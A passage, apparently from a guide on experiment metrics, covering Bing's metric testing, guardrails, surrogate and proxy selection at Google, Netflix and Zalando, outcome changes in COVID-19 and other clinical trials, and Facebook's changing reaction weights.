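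Sessions per user is the part that tracks the goal, since satisfied people return, and Kohavi and colleagues made it a key component of Bing's criterion. Queries per session is harder to interpret because it can fall when people find the answer sooner or when they give up. Kohavi and colleagues therefore recommend reducing it only as long as users still complete their task. Another Bing experiment, in which the company deliberately worsened the results, supports this interpretation. According to Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, Bing's users put more effort into refining their searches but gradually lost confidence and came back less often.

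The same step helps with any total or ratio. A school's pass rate is the number of passes divided by the number of entries, so it rises if the school stops entering weak pupils. Microsoft's *STEDII Properties of a Good Metric* similarly warns that click-through rate, which is clicks divided by views of the link, may rise only because the link got fewer views.

After laying out the parts, the designer can list what must not get worse. For Bing, that would include how often people return and whether they find what they came for. For a school, it might include attendance, the hours pupils spend on homework and performance in subjects outside the score.

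### Test the candidates

A candidate metric needs three properties. It should be *sensitive*, moving detectably when something real has changed. It should have the right *direction*, rising when the goal improves and falling when it gets worse. And it should be hard to raise without improving the goal.

Dmitriev and Wu (2016) explain in *Measuring Metrics* how Bing tested the first two. Bing kept a collection of past experiments, each labelled as good or bad for users. The people who ran each experiment agreed on its label with a panel of analysts. They used user studies and feedback as well as the existing metrics, because labels based on the existing metrics alone would have favoured those metrics. Launch decisions were not reliable labels, since companies also launch changes as stepping stones and run some tests only to learn.

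For each candidate they then calculated

sensitivity = experiments with a statistically significant change / all experiments

label agreement = experiments with a significant change in the direction of the label / all experiments

A metric that mostly moves against the labels is read in reverse. In Bing's experience, this applied to queries per user, where fewer queries were the better sign, and to the click rate on advertisements.

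Sessions per user had the lowest label agreement of the common metrics compared, although it seems closest to what Bing wanted. People's need to search is roughly constant, so an increase in sessions means Bing has won searches from a rival, and few changes do that within weeks. The share of queries that led to a click on a web result did best among the simple metrics.

Small changes to a metric's definition can greatly affect how well it works. One Bing metric measured the time until a user's first click. When analysts counted only clicks after which the user stayed away for at least 30 seconds, the metric's sensitivity nearly doubled and its label agreement tripled. Changing the 30 seconds to 15 or 60 made little difference to the five metrics tested. It is therefore probably more useful for designers to work on what to count than on the exact cut-off.

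The formula for label agreement ignores wrong answers. A metric that was right in 40 experiments and wrong in 30 would score higher than one that was right in 35 and never wrong. Dmitriev and Wu accept this because analysts can usually spot the errors from other metrics. When a decision will depend on the score alone, the designer should count the errors as well.

Past experiments are much weaker evidence about gaming. A participant in the workshop behind Sigerson and colleagues' paper gave the example of a company that may find that experiments which raise activity on day 7 also tend to raise it on day 60. If the company then sends everyone a notification every seven days, activity on day 7 will go up for a reason unrelated to day 60.

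For each candidate metric, the designer should write down the easiest way to raise it without helping the goal, and ask the people who will be evaluated on it to do the same. On a web page, the easiest way is often to move clicks from one feature to another. Dmitriev and Wu warn that a team can mistake such a shift for success, so it is safer to count clicks on the whole page.

A designer can also make the product slightly worse for a small group and see which candidate metrics go up, as the Bing fault did by accident. This is acceptable when it means a few days of slightly worse search results, but not when it would harm patients or schoolchildren. For them, a designer can do a rougher check using records from a period when something went wrong, such as a term when a school had no permanent mathematics teacher.

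### One combined criterion or a main metric with guardrails

Kohavi and colleagues call the measure used to judge an experiment its *overall evaluation criterion*, or OEC. It can be a composite score that weighs several aims against each other. The main alternative is to maximise one metric and protect everything else with *guardrail metrics*, which need not improve but must not get worse.

The Bing fault shows why guardrails are attractive. It raised revenue by 30 per cent and, in the hypothetical case, cut sessions by 2 per cent. If the two percentages have equal weights, the combined score is 0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 2 = 14, which strongly favours the fault. The score would be negative only if a 1 per cent fall in sessions counted for more than a 15 per cent fall in revenue. A guardrail that allows sessions to fall by at most 0.5 per cent would rule out the fault however much it raised revenue.

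Guardrails also let a good change through. A later book, Kohavi's *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, describes a new title layout that raised Bing's revenue so much that it set off an alert for suspicious results. The increase was real and came to 12 per cent, or more than $100 million a year in the United States alone. Because the layout did not significantly hurt the main measures of user experience, those measures could distinguish it from the fault, while revenue alone could not.

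The case for a combined criterion is that it counts every loss against the gain, whereas guardrails allow any loss below their limit. Suppose ten changes in a row each raise the main metric slightly and lower sessions by 0.4 per cent. All ten pass the guardrail of 0.5 per cent, but together they lower sessions by about 4 per cent. Guardrails also produce false alarms. If a harmless change has a 5 per cent chance of tripping each of ten independent guardrails, it has about a 40 per cent chance of tripping at least one.

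A guardrail metric can also miss a real decline. Microsoft considers sessions per user a poor measure of success in a mature product, because it is so hard to raise, but a good guardrail, because it can easily fall. That is sensible if the experiment is large enough. If an experiment can measure sessions only to within 1 per cent either way, finding no significant fall does not rule out a fall of 0.5 per cent. The designer should state the largest acceptable loss and require results precise enough to rule out anything larger.

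A combined criterion suits aims that can be traded off at an agreed rate, such as costs and revenues in the same currency. Guardrails suit harms that no gain should offset, and harms that people would otherwise notice too late. An organisation can use both. Kohavi, Tang and Xu, in *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of the same book, say that Bing's criterion weighs revenue against sessions per user and other measures of user experience. For a first attempt, one main metric with three or four guardrails is probably safer, because a wrong limit is easier to notice than a wrong weight.

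### Surrogates

Companies often call the long-term outcome they want their *north star*. For a subscription service, it might be the share of customers still paying after a year. Most experiments end long before that, and even a north star that can be measured in time may be too noisy to show the effect of a small change. A *surrogate* is a short-term measure used in place of a later outcome. The extra heartbeats in CAST were a surrogate for survival. A *surrogate index* predicts the later outcome from several short-term measures, so it is a composite score whose weights come from data.

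People often choose a surrogate because it correlates with the north star across individuals. On a video service, customers who click a lot probably also renew more often, partly because they have more free time. It does not follow that a change which makes people click more will make them renew. Here are the results of four imaginary experiments on such a service:

| Change | Effect on clicks | Effect on renewals |
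|---|---|---|
| Better recommendations | +3% | +0.4% |
| Faster loading | +2% | +0.3% |
| More notifications | +6% | −0.1% |
| Clickbait titles | +8% | −0.2% |

Within each of these experiments, the users who click most may also be the most likely to renew. Yet the correlation between the two columns of effects is −0.95, so a company that launched whatever raised clicks most would choose the clickbait. The designer needs to know whether changes that raise clicks also raise renewals, and only a set of experiments can show that.

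There is a trap in measuring this agreement. Suppose both groups in an experiment see exactly the same product, but by chance one group contains more keen users. That group will have more clicks and more renewals, so the experiment will appear to have raised both. Across many such experiments, the two measured effects will correlate even though no change had any effect at all. In general,

covariance of measured effects = covariance of true effects + covariance of shared errors

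where covariance measures how far two quantities move together. One remedy is to split the users in each experiment into two random halves, and to compare the effect on clicks in one half with the effect on renewals in the other. The halves contain different people, so they share no luck.

How often surrogates mislead in practice is uncertain. The best recent summary of what practitioners believe comes from Sigerson and colleagues, who held a day-long workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most participants thought effects rarely change sign between the short and long run. In 200 tests at Netflix, for example, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95 per cent of the time.

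The exceptions concern content quality, pricing and games that push players hard to spend. Facebook removed some quality checks from its ranking of posts for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, with about 0.4 per cent more views of posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, viewing time was down by 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in the comparison group.

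The participants also found it hard to beat the simplest surrogate, the short-run effect on the north star itself. They distrusted elaborate indices because nobody can explain changes in them. They preferred surrogates learned from experiments to ones learned from ordinary user records. In a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, estimates from such records were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign.

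This judgement comes from people who run these systems, and it may be too optimistic. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that there is little systematic public evidence on how effects develop, and that companies keep only certain experiments running for long. They conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment, and that even a few are valuable for checking a surrogate.

### How Google and Netflix choose a proxy

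A company with many past experiments can use them to look for the proxy that would have served it best. Zito, Greaves and colleagues (2025), in *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics*, did this at Google for a large recommendation system whose north star metric was the number of daily active users. Using more than 300 experiments of 30 days each, they calculated the sensitivity of 70 metrics and the correlation between the short-term effects on each metric and the effect on the north star in the final week.

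The more sensitive metrics tended to have lower correlations. The short-term value of the north star had the highest correlation and the lowest sensitivity. The researchers therefore searched for weighted averages of metrics on the *Pareto front*, meaning that no other weights they could find did better on one property without doing worse on the other. The front narrows the choice, but the designer still has to decide how much correlation to give up for sensitivity.

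The researchers tested their chosen proxy on more than 500 later experiments. It showed a significant change 8.5 times as often as the short-term north star. When the long-term north star had clearly moved, the proxy detected the change 72 per cent of the time, compared with about 40 per cent for the short-term north star, and never moved in the opposite direction. In other analyses, the proxy moved in the opposite direction in less than 1 per cent of experiments.

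These figures also imply that at least three-quarters of the proxy's detections came from experiments where the long-term north star metric showed no clear effect. Zito and colleagues found that in such cases the north star moved in the right direction on average, which is encouraging but does not confirm any single decision. They also acknowledge that their correlations include shared errors.

Zito and colleagues advise checking that a proxy is necessary, because a larger or longer experiment may make the north star metric usable. If a proxy is necessary, they recommend keeping a group of users who get none of the changes launched based on the proxy, and comparing that group's north star metric with everyone else's over the long term. They also recalculate the proxy's weights every five to six months.

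In *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025) compared whole decision rules at Netflix. A decision rule specifies which version to launch for any set of results, and it includes the proxy, the significance threshold and the guardrails. They asked how much the north star metric would have gained in total if Netflix had applied each rule to 123 past tests.

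A simple calculation makes every rule look better than it is because winning versions tend to be lucky (regressional failure), and running more tests does not fix this. Chou and colleagues used some of the users in each test to pick the winner and the rest to measure how good it was. One of two new rules looked far better than the other without this split, but they looked about the same once it was used.

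They recommended launching the version with the largest gain on a new proxy, provided that the gain on either the new or the old proxy is significant. They estimated that this rule would have increased the total gain in the north star by 33 per cent. The p-values were between 0.07 and 0.09, above the usual threshold of 0.05, but Netflix adopted the rule because it was easy to introduce and the possible gain was large. That seems reasonable for a metric used to guide decisions, though the same evidence would be thin for one used to certify performance.

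Sometimes a company can measure the north star during the experiment, only not very precisely. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, proposes using both:

score = a × effect on the proxy + (1 − a) × effect on the north star

The best weighting of the proxy and the north star metric depends on how well true effects on the proxy track true effects on the north star, and on the size of the experiment. In a small experiment, the measured effect on the north star is mostly noise, so the proxy should get most of the weight. As the experiment grows, that measurement becomes precise enough to base the decision on.

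Chou calculated the best weights for a Netflix programme with 15 tests, where clicks were the proxy and plays were the north star metric. With fewer than about 2 million users in each group, the best choice was clicks alone. With about 5 million it was 52 per cent clicks and 48 per cent plays, and with 25 million it was about 90 per cent plays. At every size, both the best blend and clicks alone had higher estimated returns than plays alone.

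His simulations also show a danger in using only a proxy. When a change had no effect on the north star, the proxy-only rule led to a launch more often as the experiments grew, because a bigger experiment is better at detecting a real rise in clicks, even one that brings no benefit. A designer who uses a blend should therefore set the sample size before the weights.

### Zalando: a correct adjustment that worsens the choice

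A company can try to correct for shared errors that inflate a proxy's apparent quality by estimating and subtracting them. *The Noise Is the Signal* (Provenzano, 2026) tested this correction at Zalando, an online fashion retailer, using 262 experiments and 69 candidate proxies, of which 14 were single metrics and 55 were composites. The experiments typically had more than 2 million customers in each group. The north star was profit during the experiment and the four weeks after it.

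This north star metric had a *reliability* of 0.104, which means that real effects accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in its measured effects across experiments, and sampling error accounted for the rest. The median reliability of the candidate metrics was 0.759.

Provenzano explains the problem with two imaginary candidates, A and B. A is truly the better proxy:

| | A | B | A's lead |
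|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance of true effects with the north star | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Covariance of shared errors | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Measured total | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

Subtracting the shared errors gives the right answer, 1.0 against 0.8. But the measured totals are uncertain, because the company has to estimate them from a limited number of experiments. The company knows the shared errors almost exactly, because they come from millions of customers. Subtracting them shrinks A's lead from 0.8 to 0.2 but doesn't reduce the uncertainty in the totals.

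Suppose the standard error of the difference between A and B is 0.4. Without the adjustment, A's lead is two standard errors, and the company wrongly ranks B first about 2 per cent of the time. With the adjustment, the lead is half a standard error, and the company wrongly ranks B first about 31 per cent of the time. To be as reliable as before, the adjusted ranking needs a standard error one quarter the size, which takes 16 times as many experiments.

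The example assumes that the better proxy also has the larger shared error. This is plausible because shared error reflects how closely two metrics correlate across customers, but the assumption fails for clickbait. Provenzano checked it by splitting the customers in each experiment into halves, which gave him a measure of true agreement free of shared error. Across candidate proxies, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the size of the shared error. At Zalando, the shared error that the adjustment removes therefore contained information about which proxies were good.

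He then built a simulation from the archive's own figures, in which he knew the correct ranking and gave each method the exact size of the errors:

| What the adjustment removes | Pairs of candidates in the right order | Share of the true top five found |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82% | 67% |
| Only the proxy's own error | 85% | 52% |
| Part of the shared error | 79% | 41% |
| All of the shared error (two versions) | 74% and 65% | 34% and 21% |

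Random guessing would put about half the pairs in the right order. The mildest adjustment improved the overall ranking, but the unadjusted figures were better at finding the top five. A company that wants one proxy should care more about the top of the list, although Provenzano regards the top-five results as the least settled in the study.

With unlimited experiments, the order would reverse. The version that got 65 per cent of pairs right would reach 100 per cent, while the unadjusted ranking would level off at about 91 per cent. When he removed the shared errors from the simulation, the unadjusted ranking fell to 60 per cent, behind most of the adjustments. The adjustments are statistically sound, but they need more data than Zalando had.

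Real experiments gave similar results. Provenzano ranked the candidates on half of the archive and used the other half to measure how much profit each would have brought per launch. The simulation had predicted how seven ranking methods would rank relative to the unadjusted one, and its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the results. No single difference between methods was large enough to rule out chance.

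These results all come from one company. A few unusual experiments dominated its archive, so for a typical candidate the archive held about as much information as ten equally influential experiments. The 55 composites are also built from the same 14 components, so the 69 candidates amount to far fewer than 69 independent cases. Among the 14 single metrics alone, the correlation fell from 0.65 to 0.50, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.90. The arithmetic for the two candidates applies to any company, but whether a company should skip the adjustment depends on its own archive.

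Provenzano suggests three checks for that: working out how many experiments effectively inform the ranking, splitting customers into groups to measure whether the shared errors favour good proxies, and testing the chosen ranking on experiments that weren't used to choose it. The last check also has to use one set of customers to make the decision and another to measure its result. When he used the same customers for both, the unadjusted method's score on this test rose from 0.25 to 0.56 solely because the same chance errors affected both.

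An organisation with only a handful of past experiments probably can't use them to rank dozens of candidate metrics. It can shortlist a few by reasoning about how each one connects to the goal, prefer the short-run version of the goal if that is sensitive enough, and put any spare effort into one or two long experiments.

### A one-page specification

Before any data arrive, the designer should put the choices on one page and give a dated copy to somebody outside the experiment. The page should be exact enough for a stranger to calculate the score and reach the same decision. Here is how the language school might fill it in for a ten-week trial that assigns classes to method A or B at random:

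| Item | What the school writes |
|---|---|
| Decision | Which method to use next year. The score is for the school's own planning, and the school will not advertise it. |
| Goal | How well pupils understand and speak the language six months after the course. |
| Formula | 0.8 × level + 0.2 × gain. Level is the average of the last two weekly tests, out of 100. Gain is the slope over all ten tests, with 5 points a week counted as 100. |
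| Weights | One extra point of gain a week is worth five points of level. This ranks the methods by where pupils should stand five weeks after the trial, when they take their exam. |
| Level or rate | Both. Starting levels come from placement tests that pupils took before anyone announced the trial. |
| Guardrails | Homework may rise by at most one hour a week, and attendance may fall by at most 3 percentage points. The results must be precise enough to rule out anything worse. |
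| Held-out measure | A listening and speaking test after the summer holiday, with no revision. An outside teacher sets and marks it, and the school's teachers do not see it beforehand. |
| Decision rule | Adopt B if it leads by at least 3 points, the results rule out a tie and both guardrails hold. Otherwise keep A. Return to the decision if the held-out test favours the other method. |
| Conditions that would justify a change | Pupils got hold of a test in advance, a marking error affected the scores, or more than a tenth of the results are missing. Somebody who has not seen the results by method decides. A disappointing result is not a reason. |

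## Changing the metric while the experiment is running

The last row of the language school's specification lists reasons for changing the score, because even a careful designer can discover halfway through an experiment that a metric is wrong. Keeping a wrong metric may waste the experiment. But an experimenter who changes it after seeing results can, perhaps without meaning to, pick whichever metric makes their preferred option win.

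### Picking the best of five

Suppose two teaching methods are equally good, and a school compares them on five independent metrics at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Each comparison has a 95 per cent chance of correctly showing no significant difference, so

chance of at least one false positive = 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23

If the school reports only the metric with the clearest difference, it will announce a difference that doesn't exist about 23 per cent of the time. Real metrics usually overlap, which lowers the risk a little, to about 18 per cent if every pair has a correlation of 0.5.

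Choosing this way also exaggerates the size of the effect. Even if method B is no better, the most favourable of five independent metrics will put it ahead by 1.16 standard errors on average.

The school can correct for this by testing each metric at the 1 per cent level, which brings the overall risk back to 4.9 per cent. But the correction only works if the school counts every metric it considered, and someone who has spent a week looking at graphs rarely knows that number.

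The risk of a false positive stays at 5 per cent if the person who chooses the new metric knows nothing about the results. Whether the decision-makers could see the results therefore matters more than how late they changed the metric.

### A COVID-19 trial that changed its main outcome

In February 2020 the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID) began testing remdesivir, an antiviral drug, on adults in hospital with COVID-19. The trial, called ACTT-1, randomly assigned 541 patients to the drug and 522 to a placebo, and neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was getting the drug. The main outcome was each patient's condition on day 15, rated on a scale from 1 (out of hospital with no limits on activity) to 8 (dead).

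Doctors knew little about the course of the disease when NIAID designed the trial. By March, evidence from elsewhere suggested that the disease lasted longer than they had thought. If many patients were still ill on day 15, a single assessment on that day could miss a benefit that appeared later. The trial's statisticians proposed using time to recovery instead. A patient counted as recovered on the first day, within 28 days of enrolling, that they were in one of the three best categories. Patients in these categories had left hospital or were there only for infection control.

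Beigel (2020), the preliminary report in the New England Journal of Medicine, and KQED's *Remdesivir*, a news investigation first published by STAT, give most of the dates:

| Date in 2020 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21 February | Enrolment began |
| 22 March | The statisticians proposed the new outcome |
| 2 April | The trial adopted it |
| 16 April | The public registry of trials showed the change |
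| 19 April | Enrolment ended, with 1,063 patients |
| 27 April | An independent safety board reviewed the results |
| 29 April | NIAID announced them |

Beigel puts the number of patients enrolled on 22 March at 72 and KQED at 77, about 7 per cent of the final total either way. The statisticians did not know which patients had received the drug and had no data on how any patient was doing. Nobody had yet done an interim analysis.

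The drug did better than the placebo on both the new and the old outcome:

| Outcome | Remdesivir | Placebo | Comparison (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New: median time to recovery | 11 days | 15 days | Recovery rate 1.32 times as high (1.12 to 1.55) |
| Old: in the three best categories on day 15 | 62% | 51% | Odds of a better condition, over the whole scale, 1.50 times as high (1.18 to 1.91) |
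| Deaths by day 14 | 7.1% | 11.9% | Death rate 0.70 times as high (0.47 to 1.04) |

The change therefore did not create the positive result. The difference in deaths was not statistically significant.

Critics objected to how NIAID communicated the change. In BMJ's *Remdesivir in the plague year* (2020), Dennis Bier and Arne Astrup pointed out that neither NIAID's nor the manufacturer's announcement mentioned it. The registry did, but few members of the public read it. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Fauci’s announcement of remdesivir trial findings leaves out crucial detail* (2020) quotes the health-news critic Gary Schwitzer, who compared the change to moving the goal line 50 yards closer after a football game has begun.

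Bier and Astrup also hinted at cherry-picking, because they considered the new outcome the only promising one in an earlier Chinese trial of the drug. The evidence for this is weak. The Chinese results came out on 29 April, more than five weeks after the statisticians proposed the change. They also looked about equally promising on both outcomes, with a ratio of 1.23 for speed of improvement and 1.25 for condition on day 14, neither significant.

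The criticism of the new outcome is harder to answer. The old scale counted death as the worst result, but the new outcome treats a patient who dies the same as one who is still ill after four weeks. Peter Bach, a health policy researcher, told STAT that "mortality is the right endpoint". In its first explanation, NIAID said why day 15 was too early, but not why the main outcome no longer counted death separately. A reader of the medical blog First10EM asked why the trial hadn't used the same scale on day 29, when it already planned to assess patients. That would have solved the timing problem and kept death in the score.

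Later trials showed that the choice of outcome can matter. *The statistical design and analysis of pandemic platform trials* (Lindsell, Shotwell and colleagues, 2024) describes two other COVID-19 treatments that reduced deaths but did not shorten recovery. The old outcome would not have settled whether remdesivir saves lives either, because death was only one of its eight categories.

Some of the anger was about NIAID's separate decision, after the safety board's review, to offer remdesivir to patients in the placebo group, which made it harder to find out whether the drug prevented deaths. Morgenstern, who wrote the First10EM article, thought this decision was a mistake but was "not overly bothered" by the new outcome. He said that changing the outcome early, without looking at the data, was the best possible way to do it, but that any such freedom adds some room for bias.

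ACTT-1 is good evidence that a trial can change its main outcome without letting the results influence the choice. It also shows that a properly made change can still leave out something important, and that failing to disclose the change, even by oversight, invites suspicion.

### Changes that papers don't mention

Many medical papers do not disclose such changes at all. *Outcome switching* means changing a study's main outcome without disclosing it, often after seeing results. For six weeks in late 2015, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked every trial in five leading medical journals against the outcomes its researchers had planned. They counted a change as correct if the paper declared it. Whenever they found an undeclared discrepancy, they sent the journal a letter of correction:

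| Journal | Trials checked | Trials needing a correction | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annals of Internal Medicine | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| BMJ | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| JAMA | 13 | 11 | 0 |
| The Lancet | 24 | 20 | 16 |
| New England Journal of Medicine | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 67 | 58 | 23 |

The papers correctly reported 76 per cent of the planned main outcomes and 55 per cent of the secondary ones. They also added 365 outcomes without saying so, an average of 5.4 per trial. The 58 trials include some with only minor discrepancies, so not all of them switched their main outcome. Thirteen trials left out at least one planned main outcome altogether.

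The New England Journal of Medicine replied that any interested reader could compare a paper with its registry entry and protocol. Goldacre and colleagues had found that this took one to seven hours per trial. That journal and JAMA also said they lacked the space to report every outcome, although papers in both had room for new ones. Editors at Annals wrote that planning outcomes in advance matters but is "not an altar at which to worship", because some planned outcomes turn out to be poor. They are right, but CONSORT, the reporting guideline that Goldacre and colleagues applied, allows researchers to change an outcome if they declare the change and give a reason. Goldacre and colleagues did this themselves when they added two outcomes at the end of their study.

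*Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* (2019) gives some evidence that changing outcomes makes treatments look better, an effect COMPare did not measure. In 130 of 389 trials, at least one main outcome changed between registration and publication, and these trials reported effects 16 per cent larger than the others. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so the changes may not explain the whole gap.

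Checking only the latest registry entry can miss changes to a trial's outcomes. *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials* examined 292 trials at German university hospitals and found that 55 per cent of them had changed a main outcome after the trial started, with major changes in 23 per cent of all 292. In 41 trials, the latest entry matched the published paper, and the change was visible only in the registry's history.

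### What regulators and statisticians require

Evans (2007), in *When and How Can Endpoints Be Changed after Initiation*, argues that the main consideration in changing an endpoint (the medical term for an outcome measure) is whether the decision is independent of the trial's own data. A change is more credible if the reason for it came from outside the trial, nobody has reviewed interim results, and the people deciding know nothing about them. Evans warns that a monitoring board that has seen results may be the wrong body to decide. The trial's doctors may also be the wrong people, because they can form an impression of how well a treatment is working by watching their patients.

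Drug regulators can be strict about changes to a trial's main outcome. Evans describes a large trial of aspirin that ended early because it was unlikely to show an effect on its main outcome, total mortality. The data suggested that aspirin prevented heart attacks, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not approve it for that purpose because the researchers had not specified heart attacks as the main outcome. A rule like this protects patients from chance findings but risks delaying a treatment that works.

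Regulators in the United States, Europe and elsewhere agree on common rules through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). Its 1998 general guideline on trial statistics, E9, treats redefining the main outcome after unblinding, when researchers learn who received which treatment, as almost always unacceptable.

A newer ICH guideline, E20, covers *adaptive designs*, in which researchers modify a trial while it runs, based on the results so far. The ICH endorsed a draft in June 2025. FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) followed in September, marked as a draft and not for implementation. Eglovitch (2026), in *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*, reports that drug companies broadly welcomed the guideline but objected to having to justify choosing an adaptive design.

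The ICH E20 draft guideline applies to changes that researchers plan in advance, according to ECA Academy's *ICH E20 Draft Guideline on Adaptive Design for Clinical Trials*. For example, researchers may specify beforehand that they will drop a treatment if early results are poor. Fixing a metric that is found to be wrong halfway through a trial does not count as adaptive design. Despite its name, the Adaptive COVID-19 Treatment Trial (ACTT-1) had not planned its change of outcome.

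Researchers who expect to learn more during an experiment can plan for it. Lindsell and colleagues describe ACTIV-6, a COVID-19 trial that named two possible main outcomes at the start because nobody knew whether there would be enough deaths and hospital admissions to study. The team chose between them just before the scheduled analysis, without seeing results by treatment.

A plan also needs to be public to reassure outsiders. The heart disease trial ISCHEMIA originally had a composite main outcome of death from heart disease or a heart attack. In January 2018, 11 months before the expected end, the trial added three components, including hospital admission for unstable angina, a type of chest pain. According to *Downstream Change of the Primary Endpoint in the ISCHEMIA Trial*, the 2012 protocol had allowed an independent panel to change the outcome if fewer patients than expected had an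 event, but the full protocol did not appear on the public registry until a month after the change. Adding components produces more events, which makes a difference easier to detect. It can also change what a positive result means, because an admission for chest pain may then count as much as a death.

Even a change made for outside reasons can raise the risk of a false positive if the trial has already had chances to stop early. Suppose a trial stops because results on the old outcome look very good, partly through luck. If the two outcomes are correlated, the same luck has probably improved results on the new one too. *Group‐Sequential Designs With an Externally‐Driven Change of Primary Endpoint* (Yarahmadi, Dodd and colleagues, 2025) calculates the correction. In its simulated example, the outcomes' test results had a correlation of about 0.7 and the trial stopped at its third look. The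 estimated effect on the new outcome then had to be 2.09 standard errors from zero to count as significant, instead of the usual 1.96. ACTT-1 avoided this problem because its safety board never met for an interim analysis of whether the drug worked.

### Facebook's angry reactions

People keep responding to a score in continuous use while its designers change it. The score also has no end point, unlike a trial, where researchers can report the old and new outcomes side by side when it finishes.

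Facebook scores posts to decide which ones to show users first. In 2017 it began counting each of five emoji reactions (love, haha, wow, sad and angry) as five likes, according to internal documents described in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021). An employee warned that this could favour controversial posts. The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight* says that the company cut the angry reaction's weight to four likes in 2018. By 2019 Facebook's data scientists had found that posts that drew angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news.

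Facebook dropped a proposal that year to reduce the weight of all the reactions, then cut them to one and a half likes in 2020, according to The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show*. It later set the angry reaction to zero, where it remained in October 2021. Here is what the cuts would do to two imaginary posts if only likes and angry reactions counted:

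| Period | Weight of an angry reaction | 1,000 likes and 200 angry reactions | 1,700 likes |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2017 | 5 | 2,000 | 1,700 |
| From 2018 | 4 | 1,800 | 1,700 |
| From 2020 | 1.5 | 1,300 | 1,700 |
| By October 2021 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,700 |

The first cut does not change the order, but the second reverses it. Users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence after the weight fell to zero, according to company research described by Nieman Lab (2021).

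Some commentators thought the press had exaggerated the role of anger. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* stressed that all five reactions had the same extra weight. The Cato Institute noted that people used "love" about 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so with equal weights "love" contributed 25 to 30 times as many points. That is a fair point about the total, but Facebook was ranking individual posts, and a reaction that is rare overall can still decide the position of the posts that attract it, as in the first two rows of the table.

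Facebook also had trouble with a penalty that could halve the score of a post its systems classified as bad. Nieman Lab reports that a few posts had scores as high as a billion, and half a billion was still enough to reach the top of the feed. Anyone who changes a formula should test it on extreme cases as well as typical ones.

### Keeping a changing score comparable

In the table, the first post loses half its points although people react to it in the same way. A chart that joined the old scores to the new ones would therefore show a misleading drop. Each version of a formula needs a number, a start date and a written reason for the change, and every published score should show which version produced it.

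The designer should also store the components, here the counts of likes and reactions, so that anyone can recalculate old results under the new formula. If a component is missing from the old data, the designer should start a new series and mark the break.

Recalculating old scores corrects the arithmetic but can't show how people would have behaved under the new formula. Applying later weights to publishers' 2018 posts shows how those posts would have scored, but the publishers might have written different posts under those weights. For the same reason, a quick improvement after a new formula takes effect may partly come from people learning to raise the score.

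Before switching, the designer can run both formulas on the same cases while only the old one affects decisions. This exposes errors and shows which cases' results would change. It reveals little about gaming, because nobody yet gains from a high score on the new formula. To study gaming, a website can use the new formula for a random group of users, and a school authority can introduce it in randomly chosen districts first. Both would then compare the groups on a held-out measure.

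Calculating the old score for some time after the switch is also useful. If it drops sharply once nothing depends on it, some of its earlier rise may have come from gaming or from effort that people have now moved elsewhere.

Designers should change one thing at a time where possible. Louisiana made several changes to its school scores at once in 2026. If changes have to start together, designers can calculate an intermediate version of the score that includes only one of them.

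Regular updates can keep a proxy close to the goal, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed under certain assumptions. Setting review dates in advance makes it harder to change the formula just because somebody dislikes the latest result, though an urgent fault may still need to be fixed before the next review. People whose pay or grades depend on the score should hear about a new formula before the period it covers begins, since it would be unfair to judge last year's work by this year's weights.

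### Adding speed of improvement halfway through

Suppose a company randomly assigns 200 new call-centre workers to two ten-week training programmes, A and B, with 100 in each. The score is the percentage of customers' problems that a trainee solves in the last week. In week five, the experimenter realises that this score ignores how fast trainees are improving, which matters because most of them will stay for at least a year.

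The experimenter should immediately write down what prompted the change. Perhaps a manager at another company mentioned that trainees there kept improving for six months, or the experimenter saw a graph in which B's trainees were behind but catching up. Both are sensible reasons to think about speed, but in the second case the experimenter already knows that adding it to the metric will help B.

The next step is to check whether the metric is wrong or the result is merely unwelcome. A useful test is whether the experimenter would make the same change if it helped the other programme. In this case the weekly percentages are accurate, so the answer depends on the goal the company wrote down at the start. If the goal was good performance over the first year, the score leaves out something that helps predict that performance. If the company needed people ready for a busy period in week ten, the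 score suits that goal and should stay.

*Somebody who hasn't seen the results by programme* should then decide. An analyst from another department could look at all the trainees' weekly results together, without knowing who was in which programme. If the trainees are still gaining 2 points a week on average, their level in week ten will be a poor guide to the rest of the year. That is the same kind of reason for changing the metric as in ACTT-1, where a single assessment came too early. The trainers should not take part, because they have watched their own groups and probably have a favourite.

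The analyst can *choose the new metric on one part of the data and test it on another*. She randomly picks 30 trainees from each programme and uses their results so far to compare several measures of speed, for example by checking which one best predicts the following week. She settles on the slope and defines the new score as

new score = level in week ten + 5 × weekly gain

which estimates where a trainee will be in week fifteen. The company then compares the programmes using only the other 140 trainees. With 70 in each group instead of 100, the standard errors are about 20 per cent larger, which is the price of a clean test.

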